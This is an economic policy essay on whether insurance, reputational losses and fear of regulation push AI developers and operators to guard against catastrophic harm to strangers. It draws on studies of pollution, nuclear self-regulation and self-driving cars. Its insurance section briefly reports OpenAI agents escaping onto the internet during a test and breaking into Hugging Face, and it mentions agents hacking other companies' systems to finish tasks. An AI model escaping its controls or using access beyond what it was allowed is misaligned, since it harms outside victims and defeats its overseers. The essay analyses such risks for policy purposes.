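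Full insurance against the 1-in-10,000 disaster in the running example would cost at least $10 million a year, even from an insurer that made no profit. The owners would save only their expected loss of $200,000. The other $9.8 million would cover strangers' losses that would otherwise go uncompensated. Even the executive with 80% of her wealth in the company would approve spending no more than $3 million, so she would buy the $1 million safeguard but refuse the insurance.

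A cheaper policy with a $2 billion limit wouldn't save the company either. After the disaster, the victims would collect $2 billion from the insurer and then everything the company had. The policy would protect the owners only if the harm came to less than about $4 billion. A company that cares only about its own survival will therefore insure against accidents it could survive with some help and leave the catastrophe uncovered, so buying liability insurance with a moderate limit doesn't show that a company cares about larger harms.

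### When insurance makes a company less careful

Insurance can weaken a company's incentive to prevent accidents it could afford to pay for. Suppose an AI agent has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, and a safeguard would halve that chance for $400,000 a year. The safeguard would reduce expected harm by $500,000 a year, so an uninsured company worth $2 billion would buy it. If an insurer covered the whole loss for a fixed premium, the company would save nothing by buying the safeguard.

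Economists call this weakening of care moral hazard, and it grows with the amount of cover. According to Trout, insurers can limit it by making the company pay the first part of each loss, inspecting its operations, refusing to cover careless companies, or setting each premium according to the company's precautions. If the insurer in this example cut the premium by $500,000 in return for the safeguard, the company would again have reason to buy it.

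Making companies pay the first part of a loss can backfire when a rare disaster is possible. Zeckhauser, in *Insurance and Catastrophes*, points out that ordinary policies leave the insured with much of the cost of small losses but very little of each extra dollar of a large one. Such policies work badly when the insured can avoid small losses by risking a large one. For instance, an operator might put all its agents under one central control system. This could prevent many small mistakes that the operator would have to pay for, but create a small chance that a single fault makes every agent fail at once. The insurer would pay for most of that failure, up to the policy's limit, and strangers would bear the rest.

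Insurance could also correct the incentive that limited liability creates. Suppose a law made the $2 billion company insure the full $100 billion, and the insurer priced the risk accurately. The safeguard would cut the premium from $10 million to $1 million. This $9 million saving equals the safeguard's value to society, so the company would have the right incentive to buy it. But the insurer would need enough money to pay $100 billion and some way to tell a 1 in 10,000 risk from a 1 in 100,000 risk.

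### How insurers are excluding AI

The insurance market for AI was moving away from this ideal in 2026. Ordinary business policies often cover new dangers by default because nobody thought to exclude them. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard clauses for American insurers, published three clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest excludes injuries, property damage and wrongs such as libel. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that many leading insurers have applied to use the clauses. The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI.

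*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were also spreading through errors-and-omissions policies, which cover mistakes in professional work. These policies matter more for AI agents that handle money, because general liability insurance mainly covers injuries and damaged property, and an agent can empty a stranger's bank account without causing either.

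When an AI agent attacks another company, insurance may cover the victim but not the agent's operator. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped onto the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, explains that a victim's cyber insurance would often pay for such an attack, because these policies cover a break-in whoever or whatever carries it out. AI exclusions were still uncommon in cyber policies. But the operator's own cyber policy might not pay for harm its agent did to others. Its errors-and-omissions policy would generally require a claimant to show that the operator had done something wrong, which may be difficult if the agent acted on its own.

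Exclusions could make operators more careful about moderate accidents, which they would have to pay for themselves. But exclusions would do little to change the incentive to risk a catastrophe, because the owners could already lose no more than the company was worth. Operators also can't respond to losing cover unless they know they have lost it, and many apparently don't. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risks, made this point in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026). She has an interest in drawing attention to the problem, but Lucas also reported that most businesses had not checked their policies.

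National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that AI exclusions will spread to directors' and officers' insurance. Executives might then have to pay for lawsuits over AI accidents with their own money. This could make them much more careful, unless companies found another way to protect them.

### Too little demand or too little supply?

Some insurers do sell policies specifically for AI, but the limits are small. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the reinsurer Munich Re covers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. That is 2.5% of the value of the company in the running example and 0.05% of the harm the company could do.

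George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told Hindustan Times that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Nick Studer, head of the insurance broker Marsh Risk, agreed that there was too little capacity but said this was changing. Both men's businesses profit when companies want more insurance, and a claim that companies would buy cover is weak evidence of demand unless it specifies a price.

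Still, the biggest developers may have little cover because insurers won't sell them more. Their owners have far more than $2 billion to lose, so a large policy would protect the owners as well as any victims. BP had already found that insurers could not usefully cover a company of its size, and Froot found very high prices even for hurricane cover, though insurers have studied hurricanes for decades. Insurers have far less experience of accidents caused by AI agents. Low cover is therefore poor evidence that these developers don't care about a disaster.

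Smaller operators may have less interest in buying cover. Kenneally told Hinton that most companies had not bought AI policies, although some were on sale. Many may have assumed that their old policies still covered them. But even if insurers offered enough cover at cost, the $2 billion company would leave the catastrophe uninsured unless the law or a major customer required cover.

Small policies can still improve safety. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often test an AI system in simulations before they cover it, and that a policy for far less than the possible loss can reassure regulators and investors that an outsider has examined the risk. The tests might reveal faults that could also cause a disaster. But an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, much as a shareholder's stop at the value of the shares. An insurer with $50 million at stake would save an average of only $4,500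 a year from the safeguard worth $9 million to society, so it has little reason to look for the rarest and worst failures.

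## How much reputation does a company lose when it harms strangers?

Insurance can pay for the damage a company does, but it doesn't bring back customers who leave. The sceptic argues that this loss of business can be much larger than any fine, so companies have good reason to prevent accidents even where the law is weak. The evidence supports this argument when accidents hurt a company's own customers, but much less when they hurt strangers.

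### How economists measure a lost reputation

Researchers use share prices to estimate how much a company loses when its reputation suffers, because they can't observe reputation directly. When investors learn that a company has done something wrong, they mark down its shares by the amount they expect it to lose. Researchers subtract fines, damages and clean-up costs from the fall in the company's value and call the remainder reputational loss.

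Suppose a company worth $2 billion announces that its AI agents have destroyed customers' files. Its shares fall 4% that day, while the stock market falls 1%. If the shares usually move in step with the market, the news accounts for 3 of those 4 percentage points, or $60 million. The company must pay a $10 million fine, $15 million in compensation and $5 million to restore the files. The remaining $30 million is the reputational loss.

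This method relies on investors guessing the legal costs correctly. If they expected the company to pay $50 million on the day of the news, only $10 million of the fall reflected reputation, and a researcher who later subtracted the true $30 million would report three times the actual reputational loss. News also tends to arrive in pieces, starting with a rumour and ending with private lawsuits years later. A researcher who looks at one date misses part of the fall, while one who adds up many dates also picks up unrelated news. The remainder may also include losses unrelated to trust. For example, a bank that has to stop overcharging its customers loses that profit even if they all stay.

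### British companies and their victims

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) uses a setting that avoids most of these problems. Until about 2011, Britain's Financial Services Authority normally kept an investigation secret until it had set the penalty. It then announced the size of the fine and any compensation. Investors in Britain rarely sue over such cases, so the market learned about the offence and its full legal cost on the same day.

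The researchers began with 341 announcements by the Authority and the London Stock Exchange between 2001 and January 2011, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped 28 cases because the news had come out early, and another 15 because the compensation was unclear, the company had changed hands or other news came out at the same time. The remaining 40 cases mostly involved large financial companies.

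In 26 of these cases the company had harmed its own customers or investors, most often by selling them unsuitable products. In the other 14 it had harmed outsiders, for example through weak checks against money laundering. The table gives average amounts as a share of the company's value.

| | Customers or investors harmed | Outsiders harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share value over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
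| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0 |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None (a gain of 0.43%, which could be chance) |

Companies that harmed outsiders paid larger fines than those that mistreated their customers, yet their share prices did not fall. In 2009 a writer in *The Times* complained that "There is not much shame in being on the receiving end of a fine". That may have been true of companies that harmed outsiders, though it was wrong about those that mistreated their customers.

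Armour and colleagues report that reputational losses across all 40 cases were nearly nine times as large as the fines. The losses were about five times as large as the fines and compensation combined, which is still a strong incentive.

Suppose the company in the running example has a 1 in 10 chance each year of an accident that would cost it $6.2 million in fines and compensation. That is 0.31% of its value, the average for British companies that harmed their customers or investors. If the victims were customers, the company would also lose about $46 million in reputation. A safeguard that halved the chance of the accident would then be worth $2.6 million a year to the owners, so they would buy it for $1 million a year. If the victims were strangers and the company lost no reputation, the safeguard would be worth only $310,000 a year, and the owners would not buy it at that price.

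Lost profits on the offence itself do not seem to explain the difference. Companies whose misconduct had clearly made them money suffered no larger reputational losses than other companies that had harmed customers or investors. But the gap between the two kinds of victim narrowed from 2.8 percentage points to 1.5 once the researchers allowed for each company's size, industry and payment, and for whether the case came after the financial crisis began in 2007. With only 14 cases involving outsiders, they could also have missed a reputational loss of about 1%. When they put back most of the cases they had dropped, they had 23 involving outsiders and still found no fall in share prices.

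The bigger weakness is that few of these outsiders had suffered publicly visible harm. Half of the 14 cases were failures to report transactions properly, for which HSBC and UBS paid £100,000 each. An accident that injured thousands of people might well provoke a different reaction.

### Why customers leave

A customer who learns that a bank has sold unsuitable pensions has reason to doubt its other products, but the bank's failure to spot a money launderer doesn't make the customer's savings less safe. Similarly, investors want a higher return from a company that has misled them, but they have less reason to demand one from a company that has harmed somebody else.

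Air crashes show that customers care about what an accident implies for their own safety. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, found that an airline's shares fell significantly after crashes it had caused, but not after crashes that were not its fault. Passengers died in both kinds of crash, but only the crashes the airline had caused gave future passengers a reason to choose another airline.

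Karpoff, Lott and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, describe a company that coats metal parts and dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. Fishermen downstream lose their catch, but they don't buy coated metal, so they cannot punish the company by shopping elsewhere. Its customers get the same product as before. By contrast, the baby-food company BeechNut lost money after parents learned that its apple juice was coloured sugar water. In an earlier study, Karpoff and Lott found that lost reputation made up over 90% of the cost to companies that defrauded the people they did business with.

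### Do polluters lose more than the fine?

Pollution is a better test than financial misconduct because it can seriously harm people who have no dealings with the company. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost significant value after violations, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, so damage to reputation added little.

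According to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary of the study by the asset manager Mirova, the researchers collected 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Share values fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation. Where the researchers knew the amounts, fines or damages averaged $13.2 million, and cleanup or compliance cost an average of $93.6 million.

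In the 148 cases with data on penalties, legal costs averaged 2.26% of the company's value, but its shares fell by only 0.62%. The fall may have been smaller than the legal costs because investors already expected some of them. Excluding cases the press first reported when the company settled, damage to reputation accounted for about a fifth of the fall in share value, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

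Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the original analysis and got the same result. They also found no significant reputational loss, on average, from more recent violations. Legal penalties, the main cost of polluting for these companies, had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the companies' value.

Fines are also a poor substitute for reputation because they are hard to predict, and a company that cannot predict a fine can hardly work out how much care is worth taking to avoid it. In the 1999 study, which covered 283 violations, half of the fines and damage awards were $600,000 or less, but the average was $9.43 million. Karpoff and colleagues found that neither the company's size nor the kind of violation predicted the amount well.

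In a column for VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo conclude that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to outsiders than for harm to customers, since companies that harm customers already suffer a loss of reputation. They note that banks later paid far larger sums for misconduct in setting the LIBOR interest rate and in currency markets. A larger fine can make up for the missing reputational penalty when the harm is moderate, but it cannot make owners lose more than the company is worth.

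### Employees, clients and politicians

A sceptic could reply that people punish companies for harming strangers even when doing so leaves them worse off. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine collected several versions of this argument. Workers might want higher pay to work for a polluter, and consumers might boycott it. A waste company that breaks the rules might struggle to find a town that will accept its next incinerator. If a company falsified its pollution records, customers might wonder whether it had falsified its safety tests too.

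All of these reactions would reduce future profits, so investors who expected them would sell the shares. On average, any such effect was too small to detect in either period of the pollution research. The violations included at least one serious accident, in which a storage tank at a Kerr-McGee plant burst in 1986 and spread radioactive gas over part of eastern Oklahoma. But an average over hundreds of cases can be small even if investors reacted severely to a few of them, and it gives little guidance about a disaster much larger than any in the sample.

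The method also hides much of what politicians do. If public anger leads a prosecutor to seek a larger fine, researchers count that money as a legal penalty and subtract it. A small remaining loss is therefore weak evidence that politicians don't react, but better evidence that clients and employees usually stay.

Social media may have made companies more vulnerable to criticism. Mirova reports that Nicolas and colleagues studied 114 million tweets from 2016 to 2022 about the large American companies in the S&P 100. They looked for sudden bursts of criticism on environmental, social and governance topics, leaving out those close to earnings reports or news of a controversy. Shares fell by an average of 0.29% on those days, mostly when the criticism concerned social matters or how the company was run. For a company worth $2 billion, that would be $5.8 million. The loss might not last, and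 a little-known operator might not attract such criticism.

### Harm that nobody hears about

Customers, employees and politicians can react only to what they know. University of Arkansas' *Accounting Study Reveals Firms' Failure to Disclose Environmental Sanctions* describes research by Andrea Romi, then a doctoral student, who pointed out that companies report on their environmental performance voluntarily and need not disclose their record unless the penalties are severe. Companies can also mislead the government. In 1980, prosecutors charged the chemical company FMC with giving the government false figures for how much carbon tetrachloride it had released into a river.

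DuPont's use of a chemical called C8 is a well-documented case of a company concealing pollution. The company used C8 to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By 1984 it had found the chemical in tap water nearby, but it continued to release C8 and did not warn the people who drank the water. The contamination became public mainly because a local farmer sued in 1999 over his dying cattle, and his lawyer obtained thousands of pages of company documents. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a business it had spun off, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 claims from people who had fallen ill.

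In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2017) used documents from the trials to examine why DuPont had taken the risk. They ruled out ignorance and bad governance. They concluded that polluting had made financial sense for the company, given a reasonable estimate of the chance of being caught, even though preventing the pollution would have cost less than the damage to people's health.

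"Is Pollution Value-Maximizing? The DuPont Case" found that reputation, liability and regulation had failed partly because DuPont controlled most of the information. People who bought Teflon pans couldn't punish the company for pollution they had never heard of. Regulators depended on DuPont for much of what they knew about C8, a chemical used to make Teflon, and sick residents could not sue without knowing that their water might be the cause. A company that conceals the harm it does can therefore disable all three checks at once.

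Delay helps a company too. Suppose it can prevent $100 million of harm by spending $10 million today. If it doesn't, its victims have a 50% chance of proving their case thirty years from now. At an interest rate of 7%, the company would need to set aside only $6.6 million today to cover the expected bill. It would save money by letting the harm happen, even though it could afford to pay every victim in full.

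DuPont could also afford to pay its bill, so limited liability cannot explain its choice. Its case shows that a famous brand and ample assets are not enough to deter a company that can hide the harm for long enough, but we can't tell from one notorious case how often companies behave this way.

Roy Shapira argues in *Law and Reputation* (2020) that lawsuits can supply some of the missing facts. Courts can make a company hand over its emails and make executives answer questions under oath. Journalists and regulators can then use that material to judge whether the company was unlucky or knew about the danger and ignored it. A lawsuit may therefore hurt a company more through what it reveals than through the damages. The farmer's lawyer sent DuPont's documents to federal regulators, who later penalised the company for withholding information.

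Lawsuits reveal facts only if someone knows enough to sue, and a company can often prevent this by settling early and keeping the documents confidential. Regulators can also reveal facts. The British companies lost reputation after a short statement from a regulator, with hardly any private lawsuits. A regulator that investigates promptly and publishes its findings could have the same effect after accidents involving AI agents.

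### Whom an AI agent harms

Whether reputation restrains a company that runs AI agents depends partly on whom the agents harm. When one company develops an agent and another operates it, the same victim can be a customer of one company and a stranger to the other.

| Accident | Victim's relation to the operator | Victim's relation to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes the database of the business using it | The operator itself | Customer |
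| A bank's agent sends savers' money to the wrong accounts | Customer | Customer of a customer |
| An agent breaks into another company's computers to finish a task | Stranger | Stranger |
| An agent disables a power grid | Mostly strangers | Mostly strangers |

The first accident gives the operator an obvious reason to be careful and the developer a reason to fear losing a client. In the second, savers may leave the bank, but the developer loses business only if the bank or other clients blame the model. The last two are more like pollution, because most of the victims aren't customers and so can't take their business elsewhere.

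Yet the comparison with pollution may understate how much reputation a company loses when its agent harms strangers. Customers learn little about the quality of coated metal from chemicals in a river, but an agent that breaks into a stranger's computers may have the same access to its client's computers. The client then has reason to worry that it will misbehave there next. This is one of the sceptic's better arguments, because it doesn't require clients to care about strangers.

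Clients may still stay after an accident and give the agent fewer permissions, or decide that another operator caused the accident by setting the agent up badly. They can also learn little from their own risk about the size of the harm to others. A client that fears losing $1 million of its own data will demand only the safeguards worth buying to protect that data, even if the same fault could cost strangers $100 billion.

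Share prices are a poor guide to how clients have responded to AI accidents so far. OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, has no publicly traded shares. For the largest listed technology companies, ordinary trading could easily hide even a $3 billion reputational loss, which is only 0.1% of the value of a company worth $3 trillion.

Data breaches at listed companies offer some indirect evidence. Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2024) found that unexpected breaches reduced the companies' share value and brand value. An agent that leaked its clients' records could plausibly do the same kind of damage. But the people whose records a company holds are often its customers, so this finding is mainly evidence that companies suffer for harming customers. It is much weaker evidence that a company would suffer if an agent attacked a stranger.

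### When the developer and the operator share the blame

After an accident, the developer can blame the operator for giving the agent too much freedom, and the operator can blame the model. Clients who cannot tell which is right may punish the wrong company, or neither. The developer has more to lose if the model was at fault, because an accident at one operator is a warning to every other operator that uses the model. If one operator's settings were at fault, the other operators have little reason to leave the developer.

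Legal responsibility also affects how carefully each company behaves. Suppose an operator could spend $20,000 to check an agent's work, reducing the expected harm to strangers by $50,000. If the operator must pay for the harm, it will check. If the developer must pay, checking saves the operator nothing in damages, so the operator will check only if this protects at least $20,000 of its own reputation.

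*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a user decides whether to follow an AI system's advice on an activity that might harm others, and whether to pay to check the advice first. If the activity causes harm, the user's reputation suffers even when the developer is legally responsible. In the model, this reputational loss can include any concern the user has for the victims.

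In De Chiara and colleagues' model, making the operator liable gives it the right incentive to check the AI and decide whether to go ahead. But the developer then has no reason to spend money on accuracy, because buyers cannot observe how much it has spent. Making the developer liable solves that problem but weakens checking. They conclude that the operator should be liable only when human checking is essential, and that the balance may shift towards developer liability as the technology improves.

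An operator that expects to check very little and worries about its reputation may also be too cautious and refuse to use an AI system that would have been worth using, even though the developer would pay any damages. The model shows how reputation could affect these choices, but the size of the reputational loss is an assumption. Evidence from pollution suggests the loss may be small when the victims are strangers.

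Contracts can shift legal costs between a developer and its customers. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over material its AI produced. Such a promise could encourage a developer to improve its product, since the developer would pay for the faults, but it also gives customers less reason to check the results.

An operator with few assets and no well-known brand has little to lose from lawsuits or a damaged reputation. De Chiara and colleagues cite Hay and Spier (2005) on products whose users harm other people. If users cannot pay for all the harm, it may be desirable to make the manufacturer pay the rest. Applying this rule to AI agents would give a large developer a reason to care how small operators use its model, even if the victims were not customers.

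## Does fear of a regulatory backlash restrain an individual company?

Customers may stay with a company that has harmed strangers, but a regulator can still shut it down. The sceptic can therefore argue that companies take care because they fear the government's response to an accident. The strength of this fear depends on who would bear the penalty. If a regulator withdraws one company's licence, that company bears the whole loss, and its rivals may gain its customers. New rules or a ban for the whole industry would harm careful companies as well as the careless one.

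### A penalty shared with rivals

Suppose the $2 billion company in the running example has 5% of its market and a larger rival has 40%. If value is proportional to market share, the rival is worth $16 billion and the whole industry $40 billion. Each company has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing an accident that makes the news but is too small to bankrupt it. A safeguard costing $3 million a year would halve that chance.

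After an accident, the government might suspend the licence of the company at fault, which would cost that company half its value. Or the government might impose rules that cost every company a tenth of its value, a total of $4 billion. The table shows what the safeguard would be worth each year.

| | Company with 5% of the market | Company with 40% of the market |
|---|---|---|
| To the company, if it alone would lose its licence | $5 million | $40 million |
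| To the company, if new rules would hit everyone | $1 million | $8 million |
| To its rivals, if new rules would hit everyone | $19 million | $12 million |

The smaller company would buy the safeguard if it feared losing its own licence, but not if it feared only new rules, even though the safeguard would save the industry $20 million a year. The larger company would buy it in either case. If the larger company ran eight times as many agents, the safeguard might cost eight times as much but would also prevent eight times as many accidents.

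Economists call the smaller company's choice free-riding, because it benefits from its rivals' care while spending less on its own. Careless rivals weaken its incentive to take care even further. If there is an even chance that another company will bring about the new rules this year, the smaller company's care makes a difference only half the time, and the safeguard is worth $500,000 to it.

How much an accident at one company hurts its rivals can change over time. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied the American chemical industry before and after the deadly 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India. An accident at one company harmed the others more after Bhopal than before, but the harm fell once the industry had set up a body to regulate itself. That body may have made plants safer, but it could also have reduced the harm simply by reassuring outsiders.

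### How nuclear companies came to police each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how the accident led to more regulations and stricter enforcement. According to Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, American utilities cancelled 97 of the 237 nuclear plants they had ordered between 1965 and 1978. Some of these cancellations came before the accident, so it does not explain them all. Japan reacted even more strongly to the 2011 Fukushima accident and, as Trout points out, shut down nearly all its reactors for several years.

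Utilities that had nothing to do with Three Mile Island saw that another company's mistake could ruin them. The head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives that "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the industry then changed its approach to safety. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

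INPO sends teams of about twenty people, many of them borrowed from other utilities, to inspect each plant roughly every two years and grade it from one to five. A chief executive whom Rees interviewed, quoted in Taylor and Wolak's *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (2012), used the phrase "management by embarrassment" to describe the annual meeting where INPO's president showed everyone the grades. Executives with top grades got praise and a plaque, while those at the bottom had to discuss their problems in front of their peers.

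INPO originally sent its inspection reports to the whole industry. Chief executives worried about the consequences, and the reports became so tactful that they were less useful. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. Ellis, who later ran INPO, says this made discussions more candid, but it also meant that people living near a plant couldn't read what the inspectors had found.

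Embarrassment did not always work. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The company's managers resisted for years. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission eventually ordered the plant to shut down, and an industry panel harshly criticised the managers. The company's board then pushed its top executives into early retirement. According to Trout, INPO helped bring this about by leaking damaging information to the Commission.

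In 1980 the utilities also founded Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. A utility must belong to INPO to buy a policy, and a plant with good grades pays a lower premium. The insurer and the Commission both help reduce free-riding, because a utility that might ignore its small share of the industry's reputation still has to pay its own premium and needs its own licence.

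Fear of a shared penalty can also lead companies to hide evidence. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing facts about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly.

### Why it took an accident

Taylor and Wolak report that American nuclear plants produced less than 50% of their maximum output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. Unplanned shutdowns became less frequent after the accident, especially at the plants where the risk had been highest.

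Besides INPO, Taylor and Wolak credit new pricing schemes that rewarded reliable plants, and mergers that put more plants under experienced operators. In 1991, 101 utilities owned at least part of a nuclear plant, but by 2012 ten owned more than 70% of the industry's capacity. By the same reasoning as for the 5% and 40% companies, these mergers should also have given the remaining owners more reason to protect the industry's reputation.

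A plant that rarely shuts down unexpectedly is probably better run, but its shutdown record is only indirect evidence about the risk of a meltdown. About 100 American reactors ran for some thirty years after 1979 without another major accident. If each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major accident every year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be 74%. If the annual risk were 1 in 100,000, it would be 97%. We therefore can't tell from the absence of accidents whether INPO reduced the risk as much as the safeguard in the running example would.

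A bigger problem for the sceptic is that utilities founded INPO only after Three Mile Island, although they already had good reasons to police one another. Since 1975, the law had required every operator to help pay for an accident at another company's plant if the claims exceeded that plant's own insurance. Trout notes that, even with this shared liability, operators did not create an effective body to police themselves until after a disaster.

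The amount a nuclear operator owed for another company's accident may have been too small to change this. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a report by Congress's auditors, puts the most an operator could owe in the early 2000s at $95.8 million for each plant, payable at no more than $10 million a year. GAO also examined whether operators could pay, because more of them had become limited liability companies whose parent companies' assets were protected. Limited liability can therefore weaken a company's interest in its rivals' safety as well as in its own.

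The nuclear experience matters for a similar proposal about AI. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (2025), would make the leading AI developers jointly pay for any catastrophe that one of them could not afford, with riskier developers paying more. He expects them to monitor one another and share safety research to reduce the bill. They might have far more at stake than the nuclear operators did. Still, a shared bill may do little to prevent an accident if executives don't believe it will happen.

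Nuclear utilities also found it easier to cooperate than AI companies would. Regulators traditionally set their prices and let them recover reasonable costs from customers, so a utility that spent more on safety did not lose business to a rival. This changed as electricity markets opened to competition. In a 1996 speech to INPO's chief executives, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission described competition as a new challenge for itself and INPO. By then a Republican Congress was also trying to loosen the rules that had followed the accident.

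Taylor and Wolak explain how competition can tempt an owner to keep a plant of doubtful safety running. A megawatt-hour of nuclear electricity cost about $15 to produce and usually sold for $50 to $60. During a shortage in Texas in 2011, the price reached $3,000. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt plant would earn nearly $3 million in an hour. Its owner would keep all of that money, but every nuclear company would share the backlash if something went wrong.

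### The companies that made self-driving cars

Regulators can also single out the company at fault. On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) recounts that Uber had a system for overseeing its test drives but rarely used it. Federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020.

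In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, trapped a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) reports that Cruise's driverless service was suspended and that the company had to put safety drivers back in its cars to continue testing. Its rival Waymo kept its driverless service. In August 2024 Waymo was still expanding, while Cruise had just agreed to recall 1,200 cars over hard-braking problems (Fortune, 2024).

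In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use self-driving car companies to argue that carelessness can be bad for business. They describe Waymo as cautious and the most successful on safety. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively and was about to close, while Uber was notoriously lax about safety. Tesla had also been aggressive and faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, but was still in business. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause the difference in success, partly because Cruise fell behind Waymo after losing its licence.

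Their argument doesn't assume that companies are naturally careful. They say that dangerous races between competitors, such as those among steamboat operators and meatpackers, have been extremely common because companies could make others bear the consequences of poor safety. They credit regulators with stopping such races, and regard the threat of losing a licence as an important check on self-driving car companies.

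The comparison is less convincing when it includes more of the companies that gave up. Understanding AI's *The death of self-driving cars is greatly exaggerated* reports that Lyft closed its self-driving project in 2021, and that Ford and Volkswagen later closed their joint venture, Argo AI. Neither had an accident as notorious as Uber's or Cruise's. Two of the three companies that Narayanan and Kapoor describe as aggressive or lax had left the business or were about to, and two of the other three (Waymo, Lyft and Argo) had also left. Six companies are too few to settle the matter, but in this group the more cautious companies were no more likely to survive.

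Waymo may have succeeded partly because, with Google's backing, it could afford to go slowly. Luck matters too. If reckless testing gave a company a 1 in 5 chance of killing someone before its cars were ready for sale, about four out of five reckless companies would get there without a death, and people might later remember them as bold.

The case of Cruise is stronger than the overall comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used records that ended in August 2023, before the accident with the pedestrian. Cruise's driverless cars had crashed more often per mile than Waymo's cars and human drivers, although the sample was small. Cruise's record was therefore already poor before the accident, and the loss of its licence directly stopped its driverless business.

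This is good evidence that a regulator can punish one company severely, but weaker evidence that companies become careful because they expect such punishment. Cruise had already seen what happened to Uber and still expanded aggressively. Waymo may have been cautious partly because it feared losing its licence, but it could have had other reasons.

Companies that run AI agents usually have less reason to fear this kind of penalty. A driverless taxi service needs permission to use public roads, and a regulator can withdraw that permission quickly. Most businesses can use an AI agent without a licence, so a regulator has none to take away. It may instead have to investigate, go to court or persuade politicians to pass a new law, which would usually apply to the company's rivals as well.

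### Do AI developers share one reputation?

Trout argues that the leading AI developers are in much the same position as the nuclear utilities. Business customers struggle to judge how risky an AI system is, so they rely partly on the industry's reputation. One developer's disaster could therefore damage all of them and perhaps cause a new "AI winter", a long period of little investment or interest. Each developer would bear only part of that loss, so Trout expects developers to take too little care.

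Good intentions would not fully solve the problem. Suppose ten developers independently decide whether a dangerous new system is safe to release, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. There is then a 40% chance that at least one will release it. Trout calls this the unilateralist's curse. He thinks the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the beginning of a solution but is still very far from resembling INPO.

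Trout's preferred solution is compulsory insurance through a mutual owned by the developers. He works at an AI insurer, which is a reason to look for evidence that developers share a reputation, though it doesn't make the free-riding argument wrong. Self-driving companies shared one only partly, since Waymo kept growing after Cruise's accident. AI developers might share more of the blame if an accident exposed a weakness common to all their models, and less if it came from one company's obvious carelessness.

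Free-riding should also be less severe among developers than among operators. There are only a few leading developers, so each has a large share of the industry to protect. An operator with a thousandth of the market would bear only a thousandth of the cost of new rules, or $4 million in the earlier example. Developers could discourage carelessness by refusing to supply careless operators, but they would lose those operators' business, and a rival developer might accept it.

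### When the government needs the industry

Companies fear a backlash less if they expect the government to protect them. Taylor and Wolak use this to explain why nuclear companies policed one another and banks did not. A country can replace nuclear power with other sources of electricity, so the nuclear industry had good reason to fear that one accident could close it down. Banks angered the public in 2008, but the belief that the economy needs a financial industry limited the backlash.

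Economists call the expectation of government help charity hazard, because it can make people less careful. Trout thinks it could arise in AI if a disaster was large enough to require an emergency response and the government regarded the industry as essential. He argues that American administrations of both parties increasingly see AI as critical to the economy and national security. Even without a bailout, the government might help by paying for the emergency response, compensating victims, or offering AI companies cheap loans and generous contracts.

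Trout found little sign of such charity after the Deepwater Horizon spill. BP relied on the government's emergency services and money, although the government may eventually have recovered its costs. One oil spill is not a good guide to what would happen if the whole industry were in danger, and Trout says the question needs more research.

As Trout acknowledges, anyone who expects a severe backlash should expect less of a rescue. In the example, new rules would cost the company with 40% of the market $1.6 billion. An even chance that the government would decide the industry was too important to restrict would halve the expected loss after an accident to $800 million, and halve the value of the safeguard from $8 million a year to $4 million. The largest companies have the most to lose from a backlash, but they may also have the best chance of avoiding one, because they would be the hardest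 for the government to replace.

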